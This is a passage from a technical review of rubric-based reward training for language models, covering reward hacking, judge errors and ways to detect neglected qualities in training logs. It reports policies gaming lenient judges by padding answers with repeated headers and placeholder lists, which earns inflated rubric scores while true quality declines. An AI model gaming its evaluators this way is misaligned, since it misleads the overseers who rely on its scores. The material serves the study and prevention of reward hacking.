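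The result also depends on the starting point. A policy that starts with too little coverage, as in the first row, improves before it gets worse. This is the same rise and fall that Gao and colleagues found, but it occurs here without any judging error. A policy that starts with an even split gets worse immediately, which may be why appropriateness in the medical runs had already dropped by the first check at step 50, though the judge's leniency could have contributed.

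Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply a similar form of the economic model to AI training. They show that, when all qualities have the same diminishing returns, an agent puts too little effort into any quality that the evaluation weights too lightly, even if the evaluation measures it. They also model an agent that follows the evaluation only in part and otherwise follows what people want. If half of the policy's behaviour in the two-quality model followed the true weights, it would put 8.4 units into coverage and 1.6 into care. Its rubric score would still be 23% higher than with an even split, but the true value would be only 7% lower.

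Wang and Huang describe such distortion as inevitable. They reach that conclusion by assuming that all qualities draw on one limited budget and comparing the agent's division of effort with the ideal one. A policy can fall short of that ideal and still be better than it was before training.

### Errors among the highest-scoring answers

The two-quality model has no judging errors, but when a proxy does make errors, their position in the ranking matters. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible answers of quality 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The model produces each of the first two 49% of the time and the worst 2% of the time. The proxy ranks the two common answers correctly, so it looks reliable. But it gives the rare bad answer the highest score because of an irrelevant feature, so strong optimisation makes that answer common.

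Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, turn this into a general result about reward models. They consider training with a penalty for moving away from the starting model. In the ideal solution, each answer's probability is multiplied by a factor proportional to $e^{u/\lambda}$, where $u$ is its proxy score and $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty. If the starting model's proxy scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average true quality after training is

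$$\frac{\int_0^1 q(u)\,e^{u/\lambda}\,du}{\int_0^1 e^{u/\lambda}\,du}$$

where $q(u)$ is the true quality of answers with proxy score $u$. The exponential gives high-scoring answers most of the weight. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the top tenth of answers gets 63% of the weight and the bottom half gets less than 1%.

The next table applies the formula to three proxies. True quality also runs from 0 to 1 and averages 0.5 before training.

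| Penalty $\lambda$ | Every answer ranked correctly | Worst half in reverse order | Best half in reverse order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| 0.2 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.63 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.52 |

When the penalty is weak, reversing the ranking of the worst half of answers hardly matters, because the policy almost never produces those answers any more. Reversing the ranking of the best half removes nearly all the gain, and the average quality of answers rises and then falls as the penalty weakens. Zhang and colleagues also calculate that correctly ranking just the top 10% of answers brings the result close to the best possible at moderate distances from the starting model.

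The formula assumes that the proxy score depends only on an answer's true quality, so equally good answers get equal scores. Rubric rewards often break this assumption, for instance when two equally good answers mention different facts and the rubric lists only one of those facts. Because the theory treats quality as a single number, it also can't be used to predict which qualities will decline.

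The researchers trained Qwen3-8B-Base on general, medical and financial prompts. GPT-4.1 wrote a rubric for each prompt, then refined it by comparing two answers and adding criteria that distinguished them. The answers came from a weaker model (Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite), a stronger one (Gemini 2.5 Pro) or, for the most refined rubrics, a varied set of strong models. In one medical example, two strong answers tied until GPT-4.1 added a criterion requiring urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis.

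In medicine, the policy trained on the initial rubrics beat a reference model 21.7% of the time and scored 0.300 on HealthBench. The policy trained on the most refined rubrics beat it 34.4% of the time and scored 0.351. In longer medical and financial runs, policies trained on the initial rubrics, or on rubrics refined with a single pair, peaked early and then declined rapidly. Policies trained on the most refined rubrics declined much later.

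To see whether accuracy among good answers was responsible, they checked how often each rubric picked the same answer as GPT-4.1.

| Rubric | Agreement on pairs of better answers | Agreement on pairs of weaker answers |
|---|---|---|
| Initial | 40.3% | 66.2% |
| Refined with one pair from the weaker model | 42.2% | 67.9% |
| Refined with one pair from the stronger model | 45.8% | 66.7% |
| Refined with four pairs from the stronger model | 49.2% | 68.9% |
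| Refined with four pairs from varied strong models | 47.9% | 69.8% |

The most refined rubrics improved on both kinds of pair, so they don't isolate the cause. Of the two single-pair rubrics, the one based on the stronger model's pair gave better agreement on the better answers but not on the weaker ones, and it produced better policies on all the prompt sets. This comparison is more informative and supports the theory, though differences of one to four points on 1,000 pairs are small.

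GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and chose the winners, so these figures measure how well a rubric captures GPT-4.1's preferences rather than people's. The researchers also counted ties as errors, which makes the 40% hard to interpret. A tie between two excellent answers gives the policy no signal, while a wrong ranking pushes it towards the worse answer. Ties are probably common among the best answers, because answers that meet every criterion get the same score.

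### What a ceiling changes

A learned reward model's score has no natural maximum. In the experiments by Gao and colleagues, the proxy score appeared to keep rising roughly in line with the square root of the KL divergence. In a rubric, by contrast, each criterion adds at most its weight to the score, and under group comparison it stops providing a training signal once every answer in the group meets it.

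In the two-quality model, suppose the rubric stops rewarding coverage after six units. The policy then gains nothing from a seventh and puts the other four into care. The true value is 4.45, less than 1% below the best possible. But if the rubric lists so many facts that coverage earns reward up to 9.5 units, only half a unit is left for care, and the true value is 15% below the best. A ceiling on the reward for one quality protects the others only if training reaches it early enough. By the end of the medical run with the strong judge, the policy met only about a third of the criteria for stating specific facts, so it could still gain many points from them.

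A saturated criterion can also prevent a quality from slipping. If every answer is short enough to meet a brevity criterion, the criterion has no effect, but an answer that runs too long loses points relative to the others. This partly achieves what Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell recommend, holding the remaining attributes fixed, but only for qualities that have a criterion with enough weight.

People can also inspect a rubric's parts. Wang and Huang suggest estimating a reward model's weight on each quality from its gradients and comparing it with the weight people would give. With a rubric, the weights are written down, so before training starts a developer can see that care gets a tenth of the weight. But inspecting the rubric won't reveal a quality that nobody thought to include, and a written weight is only a rough guide to a criterion's share of the training signal.

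### When no decline should follow

The theories predict neglect only when improving one quality uses up something that another needs. If coverage and care each had their own five units of effort, a rubric that ignored care might fail to improve it but would give the policy no reason to reduce it.

Qualities that compete can still improve together if training makes the policy better overall. In the two-quality model, a policy that follows the rubric exactly would need 16.4 units of effort to match the true value of 10 units split evenly. With more than 16.4 units, its answers would be better than before, even though it would still put too little effort into care. This could be why the writing policy in the last section improved even though its reward favoured unrequested material.

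Leaving something out of a rubric also does less harm than rewarding the wrong thing. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on errors in reward signals, describes an experiment in which reversing the rubrics cut a policy's score from 23.4 to 2.9, while incomplete rubrics caused only a gradual loss.

The declines in the medical run with the strong judge broadly fit the idea of competition. Conciseness fell most, and it competes directly with completeness because every added fact makes an answer longer. Accuracy competes less directly, since a policy that makes fewer mistakes can add claims without adding false ones. Safety hardly changed, and it often improves along with completeness. In the chest-pain example, adding the exceptions to the aspirin advice makes the answer more complete and safer, though one sentence longer.

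## How can neglected qualities be found in the training records?

The judge's verdicts from a training run contain most of the data needed to find neglected qualities. The basic test compares how much a quality could still improve with how much of the training signal it receives. A quality with much room for improvement and little signal is under-optimised. The test covers only qualities that have criteria in the rubrics and assumes the verdicts are correct, so it needs further checks.

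### Recording every verdict

The average reward at each step does not show what happens to individual qualities. A developer should store one row per verdict, with the training step, prompt, answer, criterion, weight and verdict. The text of each answer should be kept too, so that a judge can grade it again. The *RuACT* run produced about a million verdicts, which take up very little space compared with the model. If the judge gives each answer one overall mark, there are no separate verdicts to store.

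Training logs should label missing verdicts separately from failures. A judge sometimes returns output that a program can't read, and recording this as "not met" lowers the pass rate for a reason unrelated to the policy. *Rubrics Beyond Evaluation* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) leaves invalid verdicts out of a criterion's average but keeps genuine zeros. It also ignores a criterion during training unless at least six of the eight answers have a valid verdict. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), an open-source toolkit for rubric grading, lets the judge answer "cannot assess". The developer then chooses whether to skip that verdict, count it as zero or give partial credit.

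The next step is to calculate each criterion's pass rate, $p$, and its contrast, $p(1-p)$, in every rollout group. Many contrasts will be zero because every answer in the group received the same verdict. In *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026) found that this happened for between 52.3% and 80.5% of criteria, depending on the dataset and policy.

One group of answers gives only a rough estimate of a criterion's pass rate. When Yazdani and colleagues compared pass rates from two separate sets of eight answers to the same prompts, the correlation was about 0.95 over all criteria, but only about 0.71 for criteria that between 10% and 90% of answers met. Estimates are therefore least reliable for the criteria that provide most of the signal. Huang and colleagues reduce this problem by combining each new estimate with a running average from earlier prompts.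 With four new answers, the new estimate gets a third of the weight.

The prompts also change from step to step, so a pass rate can rise because later prompts are easier. To avoid this, Huang and colleagues set aside 128 science questions and graded the policy's answers to them at 27 points during a run of 100 updates. This requires extra grading, but it shows changes in the policy more clearly than the training prompts do.

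### Grouping criteria into dimensions

Most criteria belong to a single prompt, so a developer can't follow them individually over a whole run, but can group them into quality dimensions and follow those. Xia and colleagues use three principles for the grouping: each dimension should summarise a family of related criteria, the dimensions should be fairly independent, and every criterion should belong to exactly one dimension.

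Huang and colleagues had a language model read 64 questions and their rubrics, then propose six scientific capabilities as the dimensions, including causal explanation, experimental design and the assessment of evidence. They then asked the model twice which capability each question's groups of criteria matched, and accepted a match only if both replies named the same capability with a stated confidence of at least 0.8. Because both replies came from the same model, their agreement shows that the sorting is consistent but not that it is correct.

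A broad dimension can hide a neglected quality. In the chat run by Xia and colleagues, the score for communication style stayed level while conciseness declined. A dimension whose score stays flat is therefore worth splitting into narrower groups to see whether some are rising while others fall.

### Comparing room for improvement with signal

A criterion's room for improvement is the share of answers that do not yet meet it. Multiplying this by the criterion's weight gives the average number of points that the policy is missing. The chest-pain example shows how different the missing points and the signal can be:

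| Criterion | Answers that fail it | Share of all missing points | Signal share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: urges urgent assessment | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| B: lists warning signs | 12.5% | 6% | 80% |
| C: explains why exertion matters | 50% | 9% | 20% |
| D: gives correct aspirin advice | 100% | 85% | 0% |

Most of the points the policy misses are for the aspirin advice, which gets no signal. The signal goes mostly to warning signs, where the policy has little left to gain.

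To calculate a dimension's signal share, the developer adds up the shares of its criteria in each group, using the covariance version where verdicts correlate, and then averages the totals over groups. Averaging the shares is better than pooling the raw variances because GRPO rescales every group's advantages to the same size. Groups whose answers all have the same reward produce no advantages, so the developer counts them separately.

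Three lines for each dimension, plotted over the course of training, then show its pass rate, its room for improvement and its signal share. The following invented figures show four patterns that might appear:

| Dimension | Pass rate early in training | Pass rate late in training | Late signal share | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical facts | 40% | 65% | 68% | Still improving |
| Safety advice | 85% | 97% | 6% | Little left to gain |
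| Tone | 45% | 44% | 3% | Under-optimised |
| Causal explanation | 35% | 36% | 23% | Signal without progress |

Safety advice and tone each receive a small share of the signal, but only tone has much room for improvement. Causal explanation's pass rate is as flat as tone's, even though it receives almost a quarter of the signal. This may be because the judge's verdicts on it are noisy or because updates for other criteria counteract it. Increasing its weight could make either problem worse.

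A dimension with little signal may not need intervention if its pass rate is rising, since a policy can improve on a criterion by training on other prompts. This probably happened in *RuACT*'s run.

There is no standard definition of "much room". Huang and colleagues use a target score of 75% and measure how far a capability falls short of it:

$$\text{shortfall} = \max\left(0, \frac{0.75 - S}{0.75}\right)$$

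where $S$ is the capability's current score. In the invented run, tone has a shortfall of 0.41, causal explanation 0.52 and safety advice zero. Their method treats a shortfall above 0.05 as worth acting on, then checks whether the policy ever succeeds. In a test with 1,000 questions that met the method's conditions, all four sampled answers scored zero on 310 questions, and the other 690 had varying scores but few successes.

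Four answers are too few to show that the policy can't do something, so Huang and colleagues describe their categories as patterns in observed scores and make no claim about what the policy could produce.

### Checking whether the judge repeats its verdicts

Signal share includes the judge's errors, so a criterion that the policy always meets can still have a large share if the judge wrongly fails a few answers at random. Grading the same answers again can reveal this, because the same answers should fail again if the failures are real, whereas different ones will fail if the errors are random.

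The percentage of verdicts that stay the same is a poor measure of reliability, because two gradings can often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{chance agreement}}{1 - \text{chance agreement}}$$

It is 1 if the two gradings always agree and zero if they agree only as often as chance would produce. Suppose a judge gets 5% of verdicts wrong at random, whether or not the answer meets the criterion:

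| Answers that truly meet the criterion | Verdicts that stay the same | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90.5% | 0.81 |
| 87.5% | 90.5% | 0.65 |
| 100% | 90.5% | 0 |

The judge is equally accurate in all three rows, but in the last row none of the variation in its verdicts reflects a difference between answers. Kappa therefore estimates how much of a criterion's contrast would reappear if the answers were graded again. Multiplying the logged contrast by kappa removes the random part, so signal share is better calculated from the product.

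Huang and colleagues let a criterion affect training only if its reliability is at least 0.8. They don't say how to measure reliability or describe any repeat judging. In their science experiments they set reliability to 1 for every criterion, so the threshold excluded nothing. The threshold could serve as a cut-off for repeat judging, but only with a measure such as kappa. If the measure were the percentage of unchanged verdicts, all three rows above would pass at 80%, including the row where the signal is pure noise.

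Yazdani and colleagues had GPT-5.5 grade each answer three separate times on each criterion, and on average 1.27% of verdicts differed from the consensus. Even at this low rate, if the disagreements were evenly spread, a fully mastered criterion would be wrongly marked as failed at least once in about 10% of groups of eight answers. Cheaper judges may be less consistent.

Some kinds of criteria are harder to judge than others. Rao and Callison-Burch had Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash grade reports from three AI research systems on 931 criteria. The two judges agreed on 78.5% of verdicts, with a kappa of 0.53. They disagreed on 27.9% of verdicts about critical analysis, but on 14% to 15% of those about listing items or going into depth. A developer who measures reliability only for a whole rubric could miss such differences.

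Grading answers again doesn't catch errors that the judge makes every time. In another test, Rao and Callison-Burch asked Gemini 3 Flash to classify the length of 100 synthetic chatbot answers. It classified about 81% correctly overall, but only 14% of the verbose ones. If a training judge missed verbosity in the same way, it could keep passing long answers on a brevity criterion. A second grading would produce the same verdicts and make the criterion look both reliable and saturated.

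### Difficulty and discrimination

Even a criterion with reliable verdicts may say little about an answer's overall quality. Item response theory, a method from educational testing, estimates this. It treats each criterion as a test question and each answer as a student. In the version that Yazdani and colleagues use, an answer of quality $z$ meets criterion $j$ with probability

$$P_j = \Phi\big(a_j(z - b_j)\big)$$

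where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half at zero. The difficulty $b_j$ is the quality at which an answer has an even chance of meeting the criterion. The discrimination $a_j$ is how sharply that chance rises with quality. These invented criteria show the effect of each:

| Criterion | Difficulty | Discrimination | Chance of being met at quality 0 | Chance of being met at quality 1 |
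|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | −1 | 2 | 98% | almost 100% |
| Medium, sharp | 0.5 | 2 | 16% | 84% |
| Medium, vague | 0.5 | 0.4 | 42% | 58% |
| Hard | 2.5 | 2 | almost 0% | 0.1% |

If half of the answers have quality 0 and half have quality 1, both medium criteria have a pass rate of 50% and therefore the same contrast. With equal weights, a "met" verdict on either criterion adds the same amount to a weighted sum, even though it is strong evidence of a better answer on the sharp criterion and weak evidence on the vague one. In the theory, Fisher information measures this difference. It peaks at $2a_j^2/\pi$ when an answer's quality equals the criterion's difficulty, and this peak is 25 times higher for the sharp criterion.

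A criterion's difficulty shows whether it is too easy or too hard for the current policy, and its discrimination shows whether differences in its scores are related to quality. A vague criterion with a large signal share may be drawing signal away from more important criteria.

Estimating two numbers per criterion is hard when a run may show each prompt only once, with eight answers. Yazdani and colleagues therefore train a small network to predict a criterion's difficulty and discrimination from the prompt and the criterion's wording. After each training step, they update it in two stages:

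1. Keeping the predicted difficulties and discriminations fixed, they find the quality of each answer that best explains its full pattern of verdicts. A prior centred on zero stops the estimates from becoming extreme.
2. Keeping those qualities fixed, they adjust the network so that its predictions fit the verdicts better.

The network starts from parameters fitted to earlier verdicts, and updating it helps it keep up as the policy improves. The researchers use the estimated quality as the reward and the Fisher information to choose which criteria to judge. But a developer could calculate both from the logs without changing the reward.

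The difficulty estimates are only moderately accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.38 to 0.48 with difficulties calculated from actual pass rates. The discrimination estimates have even less support. The researchers hid one verdict at a time and predicted it from the answer's other verdicts and the criterion's wording. The full model gave a randomly chosen "met" verdict a higher probability than a randomly chosen "not met" verdict 79.5% of the time, compared with 79.4% when every discrimination was set to 1. In a separate comparison that used all the verdicts to estimate quality, discrimination improved the result by 0.7 points.

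A bigger problem for finding neglected qualities is the assumption that every criterion measures the same underlying quality. The model requires discrimination to be positive, so better answers must be more likely to meet every criterion. But if longer answers meet more of the content criteria and fail the one on conciseness, answers with higher estimated quality will be less likely to meet the conciseness criterion. The model can then only estimate that criterion's discrimination as near zero, the same as for a criterion with random verdicts. Judging the same answers again can distinguish the two, because only the conciseness verdicts would stay the same.

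The developer can also do a simpler calculation, correlating each criterion's verdict with the points that the answer earns on all the other criteria. A clearly negative correlation points to a trade-off. Yazdani and colleagues found that a single quality explained 73% to 85% of the statistical dependence between pairs of verdicts, and that much of the rest was among criteria with similar wording. They suggest that rubrics with explicit trade-offs might need several qualities instead of one.

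### What a task demands and what the data can teach

Signal share shows where the training signal goes but not which qualities matter for a particular task. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026) measure both in *RubricOpt*. They use direct preference optimisation, which trains a policy on a fixed set of answer pairs to make the chosen answer in each pair more likely relative to the rejected one. The study is not about rubric rewards, since no judge scores new answers for a reward, but the basic condition for learning is similar. A policy gets little guidance about reasoning from a pair whose answers are equally well reasoned.

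They score answers from 0 to 4 on eight qualities, such as reasoning, completeness and conciseness. Demand for a quality is the average score for that quality among a policy's successful answers to a benchmark, minus the average among its failed ones, so it shows which qualities are associated with success. In their example, a question asks for the price of six pounds of butter at $4 a pound when every second pound is half price. One answer correctly gives $18 and another gives $16. The correct answer scores 3 for reasoning and the other scores 1, but their scores on the other seven qualities are the same.

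A quality's supply is the share of preference pairs in which the two answers score differently on it. Supply corresponds roughly to contrast in a rollout group. Chen and colleagues count demand of at least 0.15 points as meaningful and supply below 25% as sparse.

By these standards, reasoning mattered on five of seven benchmarks for Qwen3-4B, but the answers differed in reasoning in only 14.6% of pairs from HelpSteer3, a public preference dataset. Completeness mattered on four benchmarks and differed in 47.4% of pairs. A policy trained on HelpSteer3 would get more than three times as many chances to learn about completeness as about reasoning. In Tulu3, another public dataset, about 41% of pairs differed in reasoning, and every quality differed in at least 29% of pairs.

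Their training results only partly fit this diagnosis. Adding written criteria to the prompts during training raised Qwen3-4B's average on the seven benchmarks by 1.82 points with Tulu3 and 0.18 with HelpSteer3, compared with ordinary preference training. But the two datasets differ in many other ways, and the same approach gave Mistral-7B no average gain with Tulu3.

Demand also measures only an association between a quality and success. Successful answers may be more complete because the policy writes more when it knows the solution, in which case training it to write more wouldn't help. Demand can also differ between models. On BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, the demands for Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B had a correlation of −0.75, and completeness was associated with success for the smaller model but with failure for the larger one. A developer would therefore need to repeat the measurement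 for each policy.

Another weakness is that each policy scored its own answers. Chen and colleagues checked the scores by asking a different judge to compare pairs of answers. On average, the judge preferred the higher-scoring answer 74% of the time, excluding ties. Agreement was lowest for conciseness, at 56%, which is little better than chance. Conciseness is also the quality that declines most often in rubric training.

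A developer could apply the idea to rubric training by replacing the preference pairs with answers from the same rollout group. Demand would have to come from a measure of success other than the rubric reward, because otherwise the comparison would only show which qualities the rubric already rewards.

### Falling behind expectations

Different qualities often improve together, so a quality's score can rise even when it is relatively neglected. If answers with better coverage usually have better style too, but coverage improves a lot while style barely changes, something may be holding style back. Xia and colleagues look for this with Cholesky whitening, which removes correlations between dimensions. It puts the dimensions in an order, predicts each one from those before it, and keeps only the residual, the part that the prediction misses.

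With two dimensions, coverage first and style second, the residual is

$$\text{style residual} = \frac{\text{style} - \rho \times \text{coverage}}{\sqrt{1-\rho^2}}$$

where $\rho$ is their correlation and both scores are in standard deviations from their means. Suppose the correlation is 0.8, coverage rises by 1 standard deviation and style rises by 0.2. The rise in coverage predicts a rise of 0.8 in style, so style is 0.6 below expectation. Dividing by $\sqrt{1-0.64}$, which is also 0.6, gives a fall of 1 in the residual.

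In this example, the residual for style fell by a full unit even though style improved, because style improved less than its usual relationship with coverage would predict. A falling residual therefore doesn't necessarily mean that answers are getting worse. If the correlation had been 0.2, the same changes would have left the residual at zero.

The order of the dimensions also affects the result. If style comes first, nothing is subtracted from it:

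| Order | Change in coverage | Change in style |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage first | +1.0 | −1.0 |
| Style first | +1.4 | +0.2 |

Both rows describe the same answers. A developer can avoid an arbitrary choice by placing each dimension last in turn, so that the calculation always compares it with all the others. In this example, that gives +1.4 for coverage and −1.0 for style.

In their chat run, Xia and colleagues found that the residuals for communication style and factual reliability both clearly declined. They do not report results for other orders. The style residual led them to read training samples and plot the ordinary scores on conciseness criteria. The plot is important because it shows that the scores themselves fell. They report no similar check for factual reliability. Style was the only dimension they described as stagnating on the ordinary scores, so factual reliability probably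 fell only relative to the other dimensions.

### Reading the symptoms

The same pattern in the logs can have several causes. The following table compares five cases, using the training judge for the second grading.

| Case | Logged pass rate | Logged signal share | Second grading | What the logs reveal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truly met | Near 100% | Near zero | Same verdicts | **Cannot be told apart** from false credit |
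| Credited but not met | Near 100% | Near zero | Same verdicts if the judge errs consistently | **Cannot be told apart** from truly met |
| Met but noisily judged | Slightly below 100%, with no trend | Can be large | Different answers fail | Looks like occasional real failures until the second grading |
| Unreachable | Zero in the group | Zero | Same verdicts | Visible, but the cause is not |
| Absent from the rubric | None | None | Nothing to grade | **Cannot be shown at all** |

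The first two cases look alike in the log because each verdict records only what the judge decided. A rising pass rate doesn't distinguish them either, since false credit can produce the same curve as real learning. Telling them apart requires information from outside the log, such as assessments from a stronger judge or a human reader.

When a criterion is unreachable, the logs show that no answer received credit but not why. The policy may lack the knowledge or rarely include the point, the criterion may be impossible to meet, or the judge may consistently reject correct answers. More samples can show whether the policy ever succeeds, and reading a few of the rejected answers can show whether the judge is at fault.

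A quality can also appear in some rubrics but not others, as in the chat run. A pass rate for style therefore measures only the prompts whose rubrics have style criteria, and it could rise while style got worse on the rest. Plotting the share of prompts whose rubrics cover each quality shows this gap.

If no rubric mentions a quality, the verdicts contain no direct evidence about it, but simple measurements of the stored answers can still help. For example, answer length can be measured without a judge, and a sharp increase is a good reason to check conciseness and relevance. Such measurements help only with qualities that someone has thought to measure, and length is little guide to whether a frightened patient would find the answer clear.

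## How can a rising score be checked without trusting the judge?

A developer can check a rising rubric score against evidence that the training judge didn't produce. A stronger judge can regrade the same answers, and the policy's probabilities can show roughly when training stops moving it towards the rubric. Neither check reveals a quality that the rubric omits, so someone also has to compare answers without the rubric. Developers should audit the rubrics first, before training, when they can still repair them.

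### Grading the same answers twice

*Rubric Dropout*, the study in which two judges' scores diverged, offers two ways to measure their disagreement. GPT-4o-mini, the training judge, gave the "proxy" score, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the "gold" score. In the main medical run, which trained Qwen3-8B, both judges graded answers to 1,000 questions from HealthBench-Hard, a difficult subset of HealthBench. A similar run in science used 368 research questions from the ResearchQA benchmark.

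The proxy–gold gap is the training judge's score minus the stronger judge's score. The overclaim fraction is the share of all criteria that the training judge marks as met and the stronger judge marks as unmet. Unlike the exploitation rate, it includes credit that the policy already had before training.

Both measures are useful because opposite errors cancel in the gap. If the training judge wrongly credits 20% of criteria and wrongly fails another 20% of equal weight, the gap is zero but the overclaim fraction is 20%. In these runs, almost all disagreement was in the same direction. The table shows the verdicts at step 600.

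| Share of criteria | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Training judge marks as met | 87.7% | 89.5% |
| Stronger judge marks as met | 48.7% | 46.0% |
| Only the training judge marks as met (overclaim) | 41.5% | 43.4% |
| Only the stronger judge marks as met | 2.5% | 0.1% |

The stronger judge rejected almost half of the credit that the training judge gave. In medicine, the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while the training judge's score climbed to 72%. The gap between the two scores widened from 29 to 44 points. In science, the stronger judge's score fell 22 points from its peak.

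The training reward was even higher, averaging 98% over the medical policy's last 200 steps. On HealthBench-Hard, the same judge gave the policy 68.5%, and the stronger judge gave it 28.2%. About 30 points of the difference therefore came from changing the prompts and rubrics, and about 40 from changing the judge.

A developer can also group the stronger judge's verdicts by quality, to find qualities that score well only because of false credit. At the end of the medical run, the stronger judge passed 31.3% of the criteria about taking the person's context into account and 35.4% of those about communication. Both qualities were therefore weak, but the researchers give no matching figures for the untrained model, so a reader can't tell whether either one declined during training.

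Regrading 300 answers every 25 steps of the 300-step medical run in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* would add only 3,600 answers to the 153,600 graded in training. But with a judge that costs 20 times as much per answer, the regrading would cost almost half as much as all the training verdicts. Saving the answers and regrading only a few checkpoints would be cheaper.

### When two judges drift apart

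The researchers' argument that a constant bias can't explain such a divergence also holds for judges with fixed error rates. Suppose a judge wrongly credits a share $\beta$ of unmet criteria and wrongly fails a share $\alpha$ of met ones. If the answers truly meet a share $q$ of the criteria, the judge's score is

$$\beta + (1-\alpha-\beta)\,q$$

This rises and falls with $q$ as long as the two error rates add up to less than 1, so the scores from two such judges can't move in opposite directions. The gap between the scores can still change. If the training judge credits every met criterion and 40% of unmet ones, and the stronger judge makes no errors, a drop in $q$ from 60% to 50% widens the gap from 16 to 20 points, although neither judge has changed. A widening gap is therefore weaker evidence of hacking than curves that move in opposite directions.

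The argument fails if a judge's error rates change as the answers change. In this invented example, two different histories produce the same pair of curves:

| | Early in training | Late in training |
|---|---|---|
| Training judge's score | 50% | 55% |
| Stronger judge's score | 49% | 44% |
| Criteria truly met, if the stronger judge is right | 49% | 44% |
| Criteria truly met, if the training judge is right | 50% | 55% |

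If the stronger judge is right, the policy got worse while the share of unmet criteria that the training judge wrongly credited rose from 2% to 20%. If the training judge is right, the policy improved, but its answers grew longer and the stronger judge began to overlook 20% of the criteria those answers met, up from 2%. The researchers acknowledge that their test can't rule out this kind of bias.

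Other evidence supports the stronger judge in their runs. Late in training, the answers were mostly repeated headers and placeholder lists, and every science answer reached the maximum length. GPT-4o-mini was also the weak judge in the runs by Mahmoud and colleagues, where models from three companies unanimously rejected much of the credit it gave.

Mahmoud and colleagues also compared their judges with human experts on about 3,200 verdicts in each subject. They measured agreement with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to "met" and "not met" verdicts. GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science, while the three panel members scored between 79.4 and 81.3. But GPT-OSS-120B, the strong training judge, scored 80.2 and 80.1, so it matched the experts about as well as the panel members did. When the panel rejects credit that this judge gave, the panel may sometimes be wrong.

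The experts graded answers from GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, which nobody had trained against these judges, so their verdicts don't show how well the panel grades the long, padded answers that appear late in a run. A developer can test this by asking people to review about 100 disputed verdicts from an early checkpoint and 100 from a late one. If reviewers agree with the stronger judge as often at the late checkpoint as at the early one, the growing disagreement mostly reflects false credit.

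### What the policy's own probabilities show

Mahmoud and colleagues propose another check that needs no judge. It measures how much the policy's answers depend on seeing the rubric. If training has taught the policy what the rubric asks for, showing it the rubric should make little difference.

At each checkpoint, they put the rubrics for 300 prompts into the policy's instructions and sample ten answers per prompt. They then calculate how probable the policy finds each token of those answers, first with the rubric in its instructions and then with the prompt alone. The self-internalization gap is the average difference:

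$$\Delta = \frac{1}{NK}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{K}\left(\ell^{\text{prompt}}_{ij} - \ell^{\text{rubric}}_{ij}\right)$$

$N$ is the number of prompts and $K$ the number of answers per prompt. Each $\ell$ is the average log-probability of the tokens in one answer. If that average is −0.9 with the rubric and −1.2 without it, the difference is −0.3, so a typical token is 26% less probable without the rubric. The gap is normally negative because the policy generates the answers when given the rubric. It moves towards zero as the policy learns to write such answers without the rubric.

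The gap is meaningful only if the answers written with the rubric stay good. In the medical run with the weak judge, the panel scored these answers 0.75 before training and between 0.79 and 0.83 afterwards. Without the rubric, the same policy started at 0.25 and never scored above 0.38. So the untrained model could already meet most of the criteria when shown them, and training closed only a small part of the difference between the two scores.

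Across the four main runs, the correlation between the self-internalization gap and the panel's score was between 0.91 and 0.97. Correlations this high prove little, because they are easy to get when both curves rise quickly and then level off. For example, the formula $1-e^{-t/100}$, where $t$ is the training step, contains no information about the policy. Yet its correlation with the panel's score in the medical run with the weak judge is 0.98 over the ten checkpoints for which Mahmoud and colleagues list values, although the 100 was chosen to fit the curve.

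That formula never turns down, so a developer couldn't use it to decide when to stop training. The step at which the gap peaks is more informative. In all four runs, the gap peaked within 100 steps of the panel's score. The two runs with the strong judge are a weak test, because both measures peaked near the end, as almost any rising curve would. With the weak judge in medicine, both peaked at step 250 for the 7-billion-parameter policy and at step 200 for the 14-billion-parameter one. For the 32-billion-parameter policy, the gap peaked at step 325 and the panel's score at step 400, the last checkpoint.

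Coming within 100 steps of the peak isn't a very strict test in a run of 475 steps, because a checkpoint picked at random would be that close to a peak at step 250 almost half the time. The exact matches are more convincing, but the panel's score was 0.379 at both step 250 and step 350, so a few different verdicts could have moved its peak by 100 steps.

A flat peak also means that stopping at the wrong time lowers the score only slightly. Across the three model sizes, stopping where the gap peaked lost at most 0.13 points of the panel's score, on a 100-point scale, while stopping where the training judge's score peaked lost between 0.45 and 1.81 points.

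Growing answer length doesn't explain the pattern. In medicine, answers became 4.1 times as long with the weak judge and 2.8 times as long with the strong one, yet the gap stopped closing only with the weak judge. This supports the idea that the gap responds to what the policy learns. But Mahmoud and colleagues ran each setting only once and found the peaks after training. During a run, a developer can recognise a peak only once the curve has fallen for a while. A better test would fix a stopping rule in advance and apply it to several runs with different random seeds.

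Each check requires 3,000 new answers but doesn't require paying for a judge. It gives one number for the whole policy, so it can't show which quality the policy neglects. It can also miss false credit. If the policy addresses the aspirin criterion with the same vague sentence whether or not it sees the rubric, the gap will be small even though the answer is poor.

### Planting a fault on purpose

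In an ordinary run, nobody knows when the policy began exploiting the judge, so it is hard to tell whether a monitoring method works. Wang and colleagues built CHERRL, a training environment where they know this because they plant the fault themselves. One judge grades each answer normally. A second adds 0.5 to the reward if the answer contains a single chosen feature, such as a particular phrase. The policy receives only the total, but the researchers record both parts.

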